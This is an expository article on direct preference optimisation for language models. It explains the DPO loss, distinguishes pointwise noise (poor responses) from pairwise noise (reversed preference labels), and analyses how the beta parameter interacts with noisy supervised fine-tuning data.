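# Pointwise and Pairwise Noise in Direct Preference Optimisation

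## How direct preference optimisation learns from comparisons

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is a method for training a language model on judgements of the form "this response is better than that one". Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues proposed it in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which developers had used to train assistants such as ChatGPT. RLHF first trains a separate model to score responses, then uses reinforcement learning to push the language model towards high scores. DPO skips both steps and trains the language model directly on the comparisons. In one of the paper's tests, on summarising Reddit posts, GPT-4 preferred the DPO model's summaries to human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with about 57% for the RLHF model's.

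A drawback of this simplification, as Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024) note in *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models*, is that a model which learns directly from a fixed collection of comparisons depends more heavily on the quality of that collection. The way DPO uses each pair of responses determines how bad data harms the model.

### From a prompt to a training pair

A language model gives a probability to every text that could follow a prompt. It works one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and the probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025, *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*). Researchers write this probability as $\pi(y|x)$, where $x$ is the prompt and $y$ the response, and often call the model a "policy". Products of many small numbers are tiny, so the calculations use logarithms. For example, a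 short summary might have a log-probability of −40.

In one post from the Reddit data, a 22-year-old man who is about to propose to his girlfriend is too nervous to sleep and asks how to relax. The model's task is to summarise the post in a sentence or two.

Training starts from a model that has already learned to predict general text. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers train it further to imitate example responses, in this case summaries that people wrote for other forum posts. A frozen copy of the SFT model is the reference model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. DPO adjusts the parameters $\theta$ of a second copy, $\pi_\theta$.

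The SFT model now writes two summaries of the post. Suppose summary A mentions the proposal, the nerves and the request for advice, while summary B leaves out the proposal. A human rater reads both and picks A. This adds one entry, $(x, y_w, y_l)$, to the dataset, where $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ is the chosen response (w for "winning") and $y_l$ is the rejected response (l for "losing"). The entry doesn't record a score or how strongly the rater preferred A. DPO then trains $\pi_\theta$ on many thousands of such entries.

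Real projects often depart from this order. Rafailov and colleagues took their Reddit comparisons from an earlier project, whose researchers had sampled the summaries from a different, similarly trained SFT model. For dialogue they used Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset, about 170,000 conversations that each end in two responses from an unidentified large model. The dataset had no accompanying SFT model, so they made one by fine-tuning an off-the-shelf model on the chosen responses alone. They therefore used the chosen responses twice, first to train the reference model and then in the comparisons.

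### The Bradley–Terry model

Learning from a bare "A beats B" requires some assumption about how raters choose. DPO uses the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It supposes that each response has a hidden reward $r(x,y)$, a number for how good it is, and that a rater prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ with probability

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big),$$

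where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. Equal rewards give 50%. A gap of 1 gives the better response 73%, a gap of 2 gives it 88%, and a gap of 4 gives it 98%.

The probability that one response is preferred to another depends only on the difference between their rewards. Adding 10 to both rewards leaves this probability unchanged, so comparisons can show how much better one response is than another to the same prompt, but not whether either is good.

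### The best model for a given set of rewards

A model that always produced the highest-reward response would be a risky target. The rewards are estimates, and Rafailov and colleagues point out that the estimates are accurate only for text that resembles the data behind them. A model that chases reward alone can also collapse onto a single answer. RLHF and DPO therefore share an objective with a brake in it:

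$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\,[r(x,y)] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big).$$

The brake is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi(y|x) \log \frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}.$$

To estimate it, one would sample responses from the trained model and average the logarithm of the ratio between the trained model's probability and the reference model's. The result is zero when the two models agree exactly and positive otherwise. Suppose only two responses were possible and the reference model gave each of them 50%. A trained model that gave them 90% and 10% would have a KL divergence of 0.37 from the reference. (With the two models in each other's places the figure is 0.51, so this is not a distance in the everyday sense.)

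The objective has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y|x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right).$$

The best model, $\pi^*$, has the reference model's probabilities, each multiplied by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and divided by $Z(x)$ so that they sum to one. The proof starts by dividing the objective by $-\beta$, which turns it into a minimisation of the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}) - r/\beta$. Moving the reward inside the logarithm turns that average into $D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*) - \log Z(x)$. Only the first term depends on $\pi$, and it reaches its minimum of zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$.

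In the formula, a larger beta keeps the model closer to the reference model. Suppose the reference model gives two responses equal probability and their rewards differ by 1. With $\beta = 1$, the best model splits its probability between them 73 to 27. With $\beta = 0.5$ the split is 88 to 12, and with $\beta = 0.1$ the odds are about 22,000 to 1. *Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) notes that all the probability goes to the response with the highest reward as beta approaches zero, and that the model stays where SFT left it as beta grows without limit.

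In practice, β is usually set low. Rafailov and colleagues used 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summarising Reddit posts. Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer*, a documentation page for the company's training software, also gives 0.1 as the default, and Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* gives 0.1 to 0.5 as the typical range.

### From the solution to a loss

Nobody can compute $\pi^*$ directly from that formula, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response to the prompt. DPO gets round the problem by reading the formula backwards. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the model:

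$$r(x,y) = \beta\,\big[\,g^*(y) + \log Z(x)\,\big],$$

where $g^*(y) = \log \pi^*(y|x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)$ is the log-probability that the response gains when the best model replaces the reference model.

The Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt. $Z(x)$ depends on the prompt alone, so it is the same for both responses and cancels:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(\beta\, g^*(y_w) - \beta\, g^*(y_l)\big).$$

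The right-hand side no longer contains a reward or an impossible sum. What remains is to put the model in training, $\pi_\theta$, in the place of the unknown $\pi^*$. The quantity inside the brackets is then the margin,

$$u = \beta\,\big[\,g_\theta(y_w) - g_\theta(y_l)\,\big],$$

where $g_\theta(y) = \log\big(\pi_\theta(y|x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\big)$ is the log-probability that the response has gained since SFT, and $\sigma(u)$ is the probability that the current model implies for the label in the dataset. Making the recorded labels as probable as possible means minimising the average, over all pairs, of

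$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma(u).$$

Each term in the margin, $\beta \log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, acts as a reward that the language model defines, called the implicit reward. Rafailov and colleagues prove that, as long as the reference model gives every response some probability, any reward function can be written in this form, up to a term that depends only on the prompt and so never affects a comparison.

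Suppose, using invented numbers, that the reference model gives summary A of the marriage proposal a log-probability of −40 and summary B −38. After some training, the model being trained gives them −32 and −50. A has gained 8 and B has lost 12, a difference of 20, so with $\beta = 0.1$ the margin is 2. The reference model gave B a higher probability than A, but this does not reduce the margin, which measures change since SFT. Every pair therefore starts at $u = 0$, when the two copies of the model are identical.

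The margin can also grow while both log-probabilities fall, provided that B's falls further. The loss depends only on the margin, so it can decrease even as the chosen response becomes less likely.

### How hard each pair pulls

Training moves the parameters a small step at a time against the gradient of the loss, that is, in the direction that reduces the loss fastest. The derivative of $-\log\sigma(u)$ with respect to $u$ is $-\sigma(-u)$, so the gradient for one pair is

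$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\, \sigma(-u)\, \big[\nabla_\theta\, s_w - \nabla_\theta\, s_l\big],$$

where $s_w$ and $s_l$ are the log-probabilities that the model in training gives to the chosen and the rejected response.

The term in square brackets gives the direction of the step, which is towards a higher probability for the chosen response and a lower one for the rejected response. The factor $\sigma(-u)$ is a weight between 0 and 1 that sets how much the pair contributes to the step. At $u = 2$, where the model's ranking already agrees with the label, the weight is $1/(1+e^2) \approx 0.12$. At $u = -2$, where the model's ranking is the opposite of the label, the weight is 0.88, about seven times as large.

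| Margin $u$ | Probability of the recorded label, $\sigma(u)$ | Loss, $-\log\sigma(u)$ | Weight, $\sigma(-u)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| −2 | 0.12 | 2.13 | 0.88 |
| −4 | 0.02 | 4.02 | 0.98 |

Rafailov and colleagues also tried a method without this weight, which simply raises the log-probability of chosen responses and lowers that of rejected ones. The resulting model degenerated on Reddit posts, and the two outputs they print mostly repeat the word "when". They attribute this to the unrestrained lowering of the rejected responses. The gradient formula fits that explanation, because the reference model enters it only through the weight. Without the weight, the gradient has no term to keep the model close to the reference model, and a pair that the model has already learned affects the update as strongly as before.

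Beta also affects training through this weight, which falls to 0.12 once the margin reaches 2. To reach that margin, the chosen response has to gain 4 units of log-probability relative to the rejected one with $\beta = 0.5$, and 20 units with $\beta = 0.1$. A smaller beta therefore lets each pair change the model more before its weight becomes small.

Wu and colleagues describe the weight as a boost for mismatched pairs. If the labels are right, this is sensible, since training concentrates on the comparisons the model still gets wrong. But the formula uses every label as recorded, so a pair that the model ranks correctly also gets a large weight if its label is wrong.

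### Surprising labels that are not mistakes

Under the Bradley–Terry model, a label that favours the lower-reward response can be correct. If summary A's reward exceeds summary B's by 2, about 12 in every 100 raters will still pick B, and their labels accurately record what they preferred.

Human raters disagree at about this rate. Rafailov and colleagues had pairs of people judge the same two summaries. When one summary came from the DPO model and the other from the RLHF model at its best setting, the raters agreed with each other 65% of the time. When both came from the RLHF model, but one at a setting that made its output much more random and usually worse, they agreed 87% of the time. Two people who independently pick the better summary with probability 0.77 would agree 65% of the time, and with probability 0.93 they would agree 87% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, these probabilities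 correspond to reward gaps of about 1.2 and 2.6, if all the pairs in a comparison are equally close. The disagreement can therefore be explained without assuming that raters made mistakes, although the figures can't rule mistakes out.

Chowdhury and colleagues model genuine errors separately from this ordinary variation. The rater's preference follows the Bradley–Terry model, and the recorded label is then reversed with some probability. If the reward gap is again 2 and one label in ten is reversed, about 20 out of 100 labels will favour the worse response. Roughly 11 of those correctly record an unusual preference and 9 are reversals, but the two kinds look the same in the dataset.

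Xu, Vemuri and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, write the probability of one such entry as the product of the probability of the prompt, the probability that the SFT model produces each of the two responses, and the Bradley–Terry probability of the label. For a given prompt, bad data can therefore corrupt either the responses or the label. A response can be poor regardless of how the rater judges it, and where developers build the reference model from chosen responses, poor text also affects the trained model through the reference model. The label can also be wrong even when both responses are good.

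## What counts as pointwise noise and what as pairwise noise

Wu and colleagues define pointwise noise as low-quality data points, meaning responses that contain irrelevant or incoherent information. Pairwise noise comes from "erroneous associations between data pairs", where an inferior response is ranked above a superior one.

The paper's illustration uses restaurant reviews, though its main text calls them movie reviews. One reads "Fantastic experience with delicious food and excellent service!" Another reads "Fantastic, uh, something food, and the service was... yeah." The garbled review fits the definition of pointwise noise because it would tell a reader almost nothing even if it were the only review. If a dataset also recorded it as the better of the two, that comparison would be pairwise noise, so one entry can contain both kinds.

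For pointwise noise, Wu and colleagues cite *Textbooks Are All You Need* (2023), by Gunasekar and colleagues, on the value of carefully selected training text. For pairwise noise, they cite *UltraFeedback* (2023), a preference dataset by Cui and colleagues, and *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), by Sharma and colleagues. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Raters can encourage it by sincerely preferring an agreeable answer to a correct one, so the citation suggests that Wu and colleagues count such preferences as pairwise noise, along with accidental mislabelling.

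The subscripts can be confusing because Wu and colleagues write $y_l$ for the review that really is inferior, whereas a dataset assigns subscripts by label. A reversed entry therefore stores the inferior text as $y_w$. Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, avoid this problem by writing $\tilde{y}_w$ and $\tilde{y}_l$ for the responses as a noisy dataset records them.

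### Where each kind enters the data

Like Xu and colleagues, Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, write the probability of an entry as a product. In slightly simpler notation, it is

$$P(x, y_1, y_2, c) = P(x)\; P(y_1|x)\; P(y_2|x)\; P(c\,|\,x, y_1, y_2).$$

Here $c$ is the label, which is 1 if the rater prefers $y_1$ and −1 if the rater prefers $y_2$.

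Pointwise noise changes the response terms, $P(y_1|x)$ and $P(y_2|x)$. If a share $\alpha$ of the responses comes from a bad source, each of these terms becomes

$$(1-\alpha)\,P_{\text{good}}(y|x) + \alpha\,P_{\text{bad}}(y|x).$$

Pairwise noise changes the label term. Let $p$ be the probability that the rater prefers $y_1$. If an error then reverses the label with probability $\epsilon$, the dataset will show $y_1$ as the better response with probability

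$$\tilde{p} = (1-\epsilon)\,p + \epsilon\,(1-p) = \tfrac{1}{2} + (1-2\epsilon)\left(p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right).$$

At a flip rate of 0.5, each label is equally likely to favour either response. Above 0.5, most labels favour the response that fewer raters preferred.

The label term depends on the responses, so pointwise noise can change the labels without making any of them wrong. If a bad source replaces one good summary with an empty one, raters will choose the other summary, and the label will be correct. If it replaces both summaries with gibberish, raters will have little reason to prefer either, so their labels will split almost evenly, as they would with a very high flip rate, even though no rater has made a mistake.

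The formula assumes that the two responses are independent samples from the same model. This is false for a dataset that deliberately pairs a strong model's answer with a weak model's. The two response terms then merge into one, $P(y_1, y_2|x)$, but the label term remains separate.

Kim and colleagues argue that only the label term needs protection against noise. Developers control how they collect prompts and responses, so uncertainty about these should shrink as the dataset grows, whereas uncertainty about human preferences persists. This argument is reasonable for uncertainty but weaker for quality, because more samples give a more accurate picture of what a model writes without improving its writing. The argument also assumes that the responses come from the developer's own reference model, which isn't true of Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset. It works best for iterative versions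 of DPO, which generate new responses during training and may therefore replace weak text.

Recognising a reversed comparison requires knowing only which response is better, but recognising a low-quality response requires a standard of quality. Wu and colleagues don't set one, and the comparisons can't supply it because they show only differences in reward. Finding pointwise noise therefore requires information from outside the comparisons, such as a separate score for each response.

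### Testing an entry by what would repair it

A practical way to classify a bad entry is by what would repair it. Suppose summary A of the marriage-proposal post includes the proposal and summary B leaves it out, but the dataset records B as better. Swapping the labels repairs the entry completely. In DPO, the swap changes the margin from $u$ to $-u$, and training then pushes the model towards A.

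Suppose one summary is "Man wants advice", the other is the word "when" repeated forty times, and the label correctly favours the first. Reversing the label would make the pair worse. Training on the pair as it is teaches the model that a vague summary is better than gibberish, which is not much use to a model that already writes sentences. The pair would need new text to teach the model what makes a summary good.

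The test gives a clear answer for simple cases and a less clear one for others.

| Case | Would swapping the labels help? | Would replacing a text help? | Kind of noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two bad responses in the right order | No, it would create an error | Yes | Pointwise |
| Two good responses in the wrong order | Yes | Not needed | Pairwise |
| Garbled response marked as better than a good one | Yes, but the garbled text remains | Yes | Both |
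| Response to a different prompt, correctly marked as worse | No, it would create an error | Yes | Pointwise |
| Text damaged after the rating, so that the order is now wrong | Yes, but the damaged text remains | Yes, restoring the text also corrects the order | Both |
| Fluent falsehood that deceived the rater | Yes, if accuracy is the standard and the other answer is true | Only with a fresh comparison | Depends on the standard |
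| Two responses of nearly equal quality | Hardly | No | Neither |
| Raters with different values | No | No | Neither |
| Wrong rating of a single response | There is no pair to swap | No | Neither |

The test is as much a thought experiment as a procedure, because anyone who could apply it to every entry would already know the right order and wouldn't need the raters.

### Misplaced, damaged and misleading text

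Suppose a software error attaches a summary of a post about a broken laptop to the marriage-proposal post. Even if the summary is well written, it is pointwise noise, because the response term is $P(y|x)$, the probability of the text given the prompt, and a good model would almost never write this text for this prompt. Wu and colleagues' word "irrelevant" covers this case. Reordering the two summaries would not make the laptop summary fit the post, so the error is not pairwise noise, though their phrase about erroneous associations might suggest that it is.

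If the error moves both summaries and their label together, the comparison is still correct for the original post, and the simplest repair is to restore the prompt. Neither category covers a fault in the prompt term, $P(x)$. A set of prompts that differs from what users will later ask also falls outside both categories, even if every response is good and every label correct.

When a text is damaged, the kind of noise depends on whether the damage came before or after the rating. For example, a rater prefers summary A to summary B, and a storage error then cuts A to its first three words. The label was correct when the rater gave it, but anyone who reads the stored texts will prefer B, so the entry has both pointwise noise (the damaged text) and pairwise noise (the wrong order). If the error had come before the rating, the rater would have chosen B, and the entry would contain only pointwise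 noise. Restoring A corrects both the text and the order, while swapping the labels corrects only the order and leaves a comparison between a summary and a fragment.

Wu and colleagues created data of this sort by masking or replacing 5% to 15% of the tokens in already labelled Helpful and Harmless conversations. They call the result "ambiguity-induced noise", although damage to the text is pointwise noise by their own definitions. Some of the damage will have left the better response better, but some may have made it worse than the other response, so the experiment probably mixes pointwise and pairwise noise in unknown proportions.

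A fluent falsehood is harder to classify. For example, one answer to a question about an obscure treaty might give the wrong date in a confident, well-organised paragraph, while another gives the right date in a clumsy sentence. A rater who doesn't know the date picks the confident answer, and the dataset records that choice. The label is correct if the reward is defined as what raters prefer, but wrong if it is defined as what they would prefer if they knew the facts. In the second case, swapping the chosen and rejected responses corrects the label.

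Wu and colleagues don't specify which of these standards their definition uses, though their citation of work on sycophancy supports the informed one. By that standard the entry contains pairwise noise. It may also contain pointwise noise, depending on how one reads their definition, because the false answer is of low quality but is neither irrelevant nor incoherent. If both answers are false, swapping them can't help, because the problem is in the responses. A second rater may well repeat an error caused by a fluent falsehood, unlike a slip, because text that deceived one person is likely to deceive another.

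### Near ties and disagreements

When two responses are almost equally good, the label carries little information about which is better. For a reward gap of 0.1, the Bradley–Terry model predicts that raters will choose the better response only about 52% of the time.

*Elo-Evolve* (2026), which proposes training language models through competition with one another, reports low accuracy for a model judging such pairs. At the smallest quality gap, the model picked the better response in 55.1% of comparisons, over 288 pairs with three comparisons each. Accuracy rose to 64.4% at a gap of three points, then fell to 56.2% at four points, though with only 53 pairs at that gap. One could call the remaining 45% at the smallest gap pairwise noise, but that is no reason to reverse a label from such a pair, because the label is still slightly more likely to be right than wrong.

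Raters with strong preferences who disagree over values can produce the same label statistics as raters who are nearly indifferent. Suppose 60% of raters strongly prefer a blunt answer to a medical question and 40% strongly prefer a gentle one. If each pair gets one label from a randomly chosen rater, DPO will infer a reward gap of $\log(0.6/0.4) \approx 0.4$ in favour of bluntness. It would infer the same gap if all the raters were nearly indifferent and leaned slightly towards bluntness. Swapping the minority's labels would remove their preference from the data, and replacing the text wouldn't settle what a good answer is.

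Kim and colleagues count this kind of subjectivity as label noise, along with inconsistent judgements by the same person at different times and errors by AI judges. All of these affect the label term, but they need different treatment. A second rating will often expose a careless mistake, but when raters differ in their values, further ratings only measure the split more precisely.

### Other ways to classify preference noise

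Several later papers subdivide the errors and uncertainties in the label term, and leave the quality of the responses aside. Im and Li distinguish random mislabelling from uncertain judgement. In their "$\epsilon$-mislabelled" data, every label starts out correct and then reverses with the same probability $\epsilon$. In their "$\omega$-uncertain" data, the probability of a correct label depends on how far apart the responses are:

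$$P(y_w \succ y_l) = \sigma\!\left(\frac{r^*(y_w) - r^*(y_l)}{\omega}\right),$$

where $r^*$ is the true reward and $y_w$ the response that really is better. As $\omega$ grows, the labels approach random guesses. The formulas imply the following shares of labels that favour the worse response.

| Reward gap | Mislabelled, $\epsilon = 0.1$ | Uncertain, $\omega = 1$ | Uncertain, $\omega = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
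| 0.5 | 10% | 38% | 44% |
| 2 | 10% | 12% | 27% |
| 4 | 10% | 2% | 12% |

Mislabelling is equally common at every gap, so it can reverse even an obvious comparison, while uncertainty mostly affects close ones. At $\omega = 1$ the formula is the Bradley–Terry model, so data with this much "noise" match DPO's assumptions exactly.

A larger $\omega$ has the same effect as dividing every reward by $\omega$. The best model in section one's formula depends on the reward divided by $\beta$, so with unlimited data and a fully flexible model, training on labels with $\omega = 2$ and $\beta = 0.1$ would give the same result as $\omega = 1$ and $\beta = 0.2$. Halving $\beta$ would therefore compensate exactly for doubling $\omega$. No single change of scale can compensate for random mislabelling, because mislabelling changes the reward gap implied by the preference probabilities by a different proportion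 in each pair.

For their theoretical results, though, Im and Li can treat the two alike. They convert $\omega$ into an equivalent flip rate, and their guarantees about accuracy on new comparisons carry over with small corrections. The conversion relies on their assumption that the data form two clusters of a particular shape. It gives only an overall rate, so someone deciding which individual labels to correct would still need to know whether the errors fall mainly on close pairs.

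Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *wDPO*, separate "hard noise", meaning reversed labels, from ambiguous comparisons between nearly indistinguishable responses, and stress that ambiguous comparisons are not incorrect. Their method partly reverses the labels of a few strongly inconsistent pairs and limits the largest losses among ambiguous pairs. It addresses ambiguous pairs because they can take up a large part of each training step, since a pair whose margin stays near zero keeps a much larger weight than one the model has already learned.

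One analysis of a safety dataset defines a reversed pair as one whose chosen response has a lower reward score than its rejected response. The chosen response could be a fluent falsehood whose error the reward model detected, a text damaged after it was rated, or a sincere minority preference. The category is useful for deciding how to train, but it groups pairs by reward score, and their causes may have little in common.

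A different problem arises when a single label has to summarise several qualities. *Learning from Noisy Preferences* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem in image-generation models. People judge an image by its beauty, its detail and its match to the prompt, but existing datasets usually record only an overall winner. An image that wins on beauty but loses on detail then counts as better in every respect. Liu, Li and colleagues show that such labels push training in conflicting directions, and they call this label noise. They treat the conflicting pairs as unlabelled until a model trained on the consistent pairs can relabel them.

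The same thing can happen with text. Suppose summary A scores 3 for accuracy and 1 for style, while summary B scores 1 and 2. A rater who gives accuracy a weight of $w$ and style a weight of $1-w$ prefers A if

$$3w + (1-w) > w + 2(1-w),$$

which simplifies to $w > 1/3$. Raters on either side of that threshold will give opposite labels, and all of them will be right about the summaries. Separate labels for accuracy and style would resolve the conflict. A new overall label, whether from a person or a model, can only choose one way of trading the two qualities against each other.

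### Other meanings of "pointwise"

Researchers also use "pointwise" and "pairwise" to describe methods, regardless of where the noise is. This usage is common in learning to rank, which trains search engines to order documents. A pointwise loss is computed from one document at a time, and a pairwise loss from two. *Noise tolerance of learning to rank under class-conditional label noise* (2022) studies both kinds of loss under the same noise, wrong relevance labels on individual documents. The documents are intact, so this is not pointwise noise in Wu and colleagues' sense.

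*Learning the Gain Values and Discount Factors of DCG* (2012), an earlier paper in the same field about a standard score for ranked search results, comes closer to their division. In one test, which corresponds directly to pairwise noise, the researchers reversed between 5 and 40 of 200 comparisons between ranked lists, and the quality of the result fell as the number of reversals grew. In another, they randomly changed the grades of individual documents. This corrupts information about single items, but it changes their grades rather than their content.

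*Elo-Evolve* uses the distinction to compare the errors a judge makes when scoring each response separately with those it makes when comparing two. It estimates that comparison is about 4.5 times less noisy, even at the smallest quality gap. Wu and colleagues also use "pointwise" in another sense, attributing "pointwise robustness" to a method that adjusts the weights of the possible class labels for one example. That method is for classification and involves no responses of good or bad quality.

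Wrong ratings of single responses, such as a mistaken thumbs-up, fall outside both of Wu and colleagues' categories. The text may be perfectly good, and there is no comparison to reverse. The error can still turn into pairwise noise if developers later build pairs from the ratings. The paper on relevance labels gives a rule for this kind of conversion. If $Y_i$ and $Y_j$ are the labels of two items, the label of the pair is

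$$Y_{ij} = \frac{Y_i - Y_j + 1}{2},$$

where a value of 1 means that item $i$ wins, 0 means that item $j$ wins and ½ is a tie. Take a good item with a label of 1 and a bad one with a label of 0. One wrong label turns the win into a tie, and it takes two to reverse it. If each label is wrong independently one time in ten, only 1% of such pairs reverse, while 18% become ties and drop out of the comparison.

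With finer scores, a single wrong score can reverse several comparisons. Suppose developers score four responses to a prompt and build all six possible pairs. Each response appears in three pairs, so a good response with a score that is far too low can lose three comparisons it should have won. Im and Li's model of mislabelling assumes that each comparison reverses independently, so it doesn't describe these errors, which all come from the same wrong score.

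## Pointwise noise in the reference model and the role of beta

Wu and colleagues describe DPO as inherently robust to pointwise noise and conclude that more of this noise calls for a smaller beta. In their experiments, they added poor responses to the SFT data but left the DPO pairs unchanged. The results therefore show how DPO performs with a degraded reference model, but not how it performs when the pairs themselves contain poor responses.

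DPO uses the SFT model as both its reference model and its starting point, so poor SFT data affects both. The experiments can't separate these effects.

### Two experiments with noisy SFT data

One experiment used IMDB, a dataset of film reviews. The model, GPT-2-large, had to write positive reviews, and a sentiment classifier called SiEBERT supplied the reward. Wu and colleagues took good SFT examples from a fine-tuned copy of GPT-2-large and bad ones from the original, untuned model. At a noise ratio of 20%, the untuned model had written 20% of the examples. (One sentence in the paper describes the noise as low-quality pairs, but the appendix states that the data for the DPO stage stayed the same.)

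They then plotted each DPO model's reward against its KL divergence from the reference model. With $\beta = 0.1$, the rewards levelled off once the divergence passed about 10, and the model with good SFT data did significantly better than the one with bad data. When all the SFT examples were bad, $\beta = 0.01$ gave better results than $\beta = 0.1$.

The comparison between good and bad SFT data is harsher on the noisy model than it looks, because each model's divergence is measured from its own reference, and a model with a worse reference must move further from it to earn the same reward. In the setting with 100% noise, GPT-2-large was trained on text it had generated itself. A model already gives its own samples the right probabilities, so this training should have changed it little, and the result is close to a finding about skipping SFT altogether.

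The other experiment used Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless (HH) dataset and Pythia 2.8B. SFT normally trains the model to imitate the chosen responses. Wu and colleagues replaced a share of these with the rejected responses to the same prompts, then ran DPO on the original pairs. As the share grew, the value of beta that gave the highest win rate fell.

Rejected responses are a mild form of noise, since most are relevant and coherent, and they often lost only narrowly. But training the reference model to imitate them raises the probability of the same responses that DPO then has to make less likely, so the model begins DPO biased against the preference labels.

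The paper presents the pointwise results only as graphs, so the size of the gains is hard to judge. In a separate test on the unaltered HH data, raising beta from 0.1 to 0.15 changed the win rate from 54.4% to 55.4%. Nearby values of beta can evidently give very similar results, so the exact best value may be uncertain.

Both models are also small and old by the standards of 2026. GPT-2-large dates from 2019 and has 774 million parameters, and Pythia 2.8B dates from 2023. Wu and colleagues trained a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model elsewhere in the paper, but not in these tests. How far the best beta would move in a current model is an open question.

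### How a smaller beta can compensate

The formula for the best model in section one explains why lowering beta might help. Dividing the formula for one response by the formula for another removes $Z(x)$ and leaves the odds between them:

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1|x)}{\pi^*(y_2|x)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2|x)}\; \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)}{\beta}\right).$$

The final odds are the reference model's odds multiplied by a factor that depends on the reward gap and beta. If noise worsens the reference odds, a smaller beta can compensate by increasing this factor.

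In a simple example, a prompt has one good and one bad response, with a reward gap of 1 and $\beta = 1$. After clean SFT, the reference model favours the good response by 4 to 1. The best model multiplies these odds by $\exp(1/\beta) \approx 2.7$, so it favours the good response by 10.9 to 1, a probability of 92%. If noisy SFT data reduce the reference odds to 1 to 1, the same beta gives final odds of 2.7 to 1, or 73%. Getting back to 10.9 to 1 requires $1/\beta = \log 10.9 \approx 2.39$, which gives a beta of about 0.42.

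More generally, if noise divides the reference odds by $k$ and the reward gap is $\Delta r$, the new value $\beta_{\text{new}}$ that restores the final odds satisfies

$$\frac{1}{\beta_{\text{new}}} = \frac{1}{\beta} + \frac{\log k}{\Delta r}.$$

At the usual setting of $\beta = 0.1$, correcting the same damage only requires lowering $\beta$ to 0.088. The exponential is already about 22,000, so the reference odds have little influence on the result.

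This makes the IMDB result look surprisingly large. For a reward gap of 1, lowering $\beta$ from 0.1 to 0.01 would offset a change of 90 in the reference log-odds. That is possible for a long text, since it is 0.9 per token over 100 tokens. But the smaller $\beta$ may also have helped simply by letting the model move further from a bad starting point in the time available. The formula describes the end point of unlimited training, whereas real training stops after a fixed number of steps. With $\beta = 0.01$, a pair's weight doesn't fall to 0.12 until the chosen response has gained 200 units of log-probability relative to the rejected one, compared with 20 units at $\beta = 0.1$.

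### What a smaller beta cannot restore

With more than two responses, a single value of beta can't restore the odds between all of them. In the example with a third response added, A is good and has a reward of 1, while B is bland, C is garbled, and both have a reward of 0. Clean SFT gives reference odds of 4:1:1. Noise makes C as common as A, so the odds become 4:1:4. Lowering beta from 1 to 0.42 restores A's advantage over C to 10.9 to 1, but it also raises A's advantage over B, which the noise hadn't affected, from 10.9 to about 43 to 1.

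The odds between B and C are a more serious problem. They began at 1 to 1 and are now 1 to 4, and no value of beta will change them, because the odds between responses with equal rewards depend only on the reference model. In the IMDB experiment the reward measured only sentiment, so a fluent positive review and a garbled one might receive the same reward. If noisy SFT data made garbled positive reviews more common, lowering beta would not make the model more fluent, and the problem would not show up in the graph of rewards.

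Good responses that the reference model almost never produces are also difficult to recover. If the reference odds in the two-response example fell to one in a million, the formula would still restore the original result with a beta of about 0.06. But DPO learns only from the responses in its pairs. If none of them resembles the missing kind of response, nothing in the loss specifically makes such responses more likely.

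A small beta also magnifies the effect of errors in the reward. Suppose two responses are equally good, but the comparisons wrongly imply a reward gap of 0.5. If the reference model gives both responses the same probability, the best model would favour one of them by 1.6 to 1 at $\beta = 1$, by 3.3 to 1 at $\beta = 0.42$, and by more than 3,000 to 1 at $\beta = 0.06$. Lowering beta makes the model rely less on the reference model and more on the comparisons, which helps only if the comparisons are reliable enough.

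All these calculations assume a model that can represent any set of probabilities. Real language models share a limited number of parameters among all prompts and responses, so changing one probability usually changes others. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) analyses the effects of this limit, assuming unlimited preference data that follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly. The analysis is most accurate when beta is large. Even under these conditions, and even when the reference model spreads its probability evenly over the responses, DPO can reverse the order of preferences and reduce the expected reward. Training may therefore not reach the right odds even when they can be restored in theory.

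### The argument from noise to beta

Wu and colleagues support their advice about beta with a theoretical argument. Noisy SFT data make the reference model unreliable, so the search should cover a wider range of models around it. A smaller beta corresponds to a wider search, so beta should fall as noise rises.

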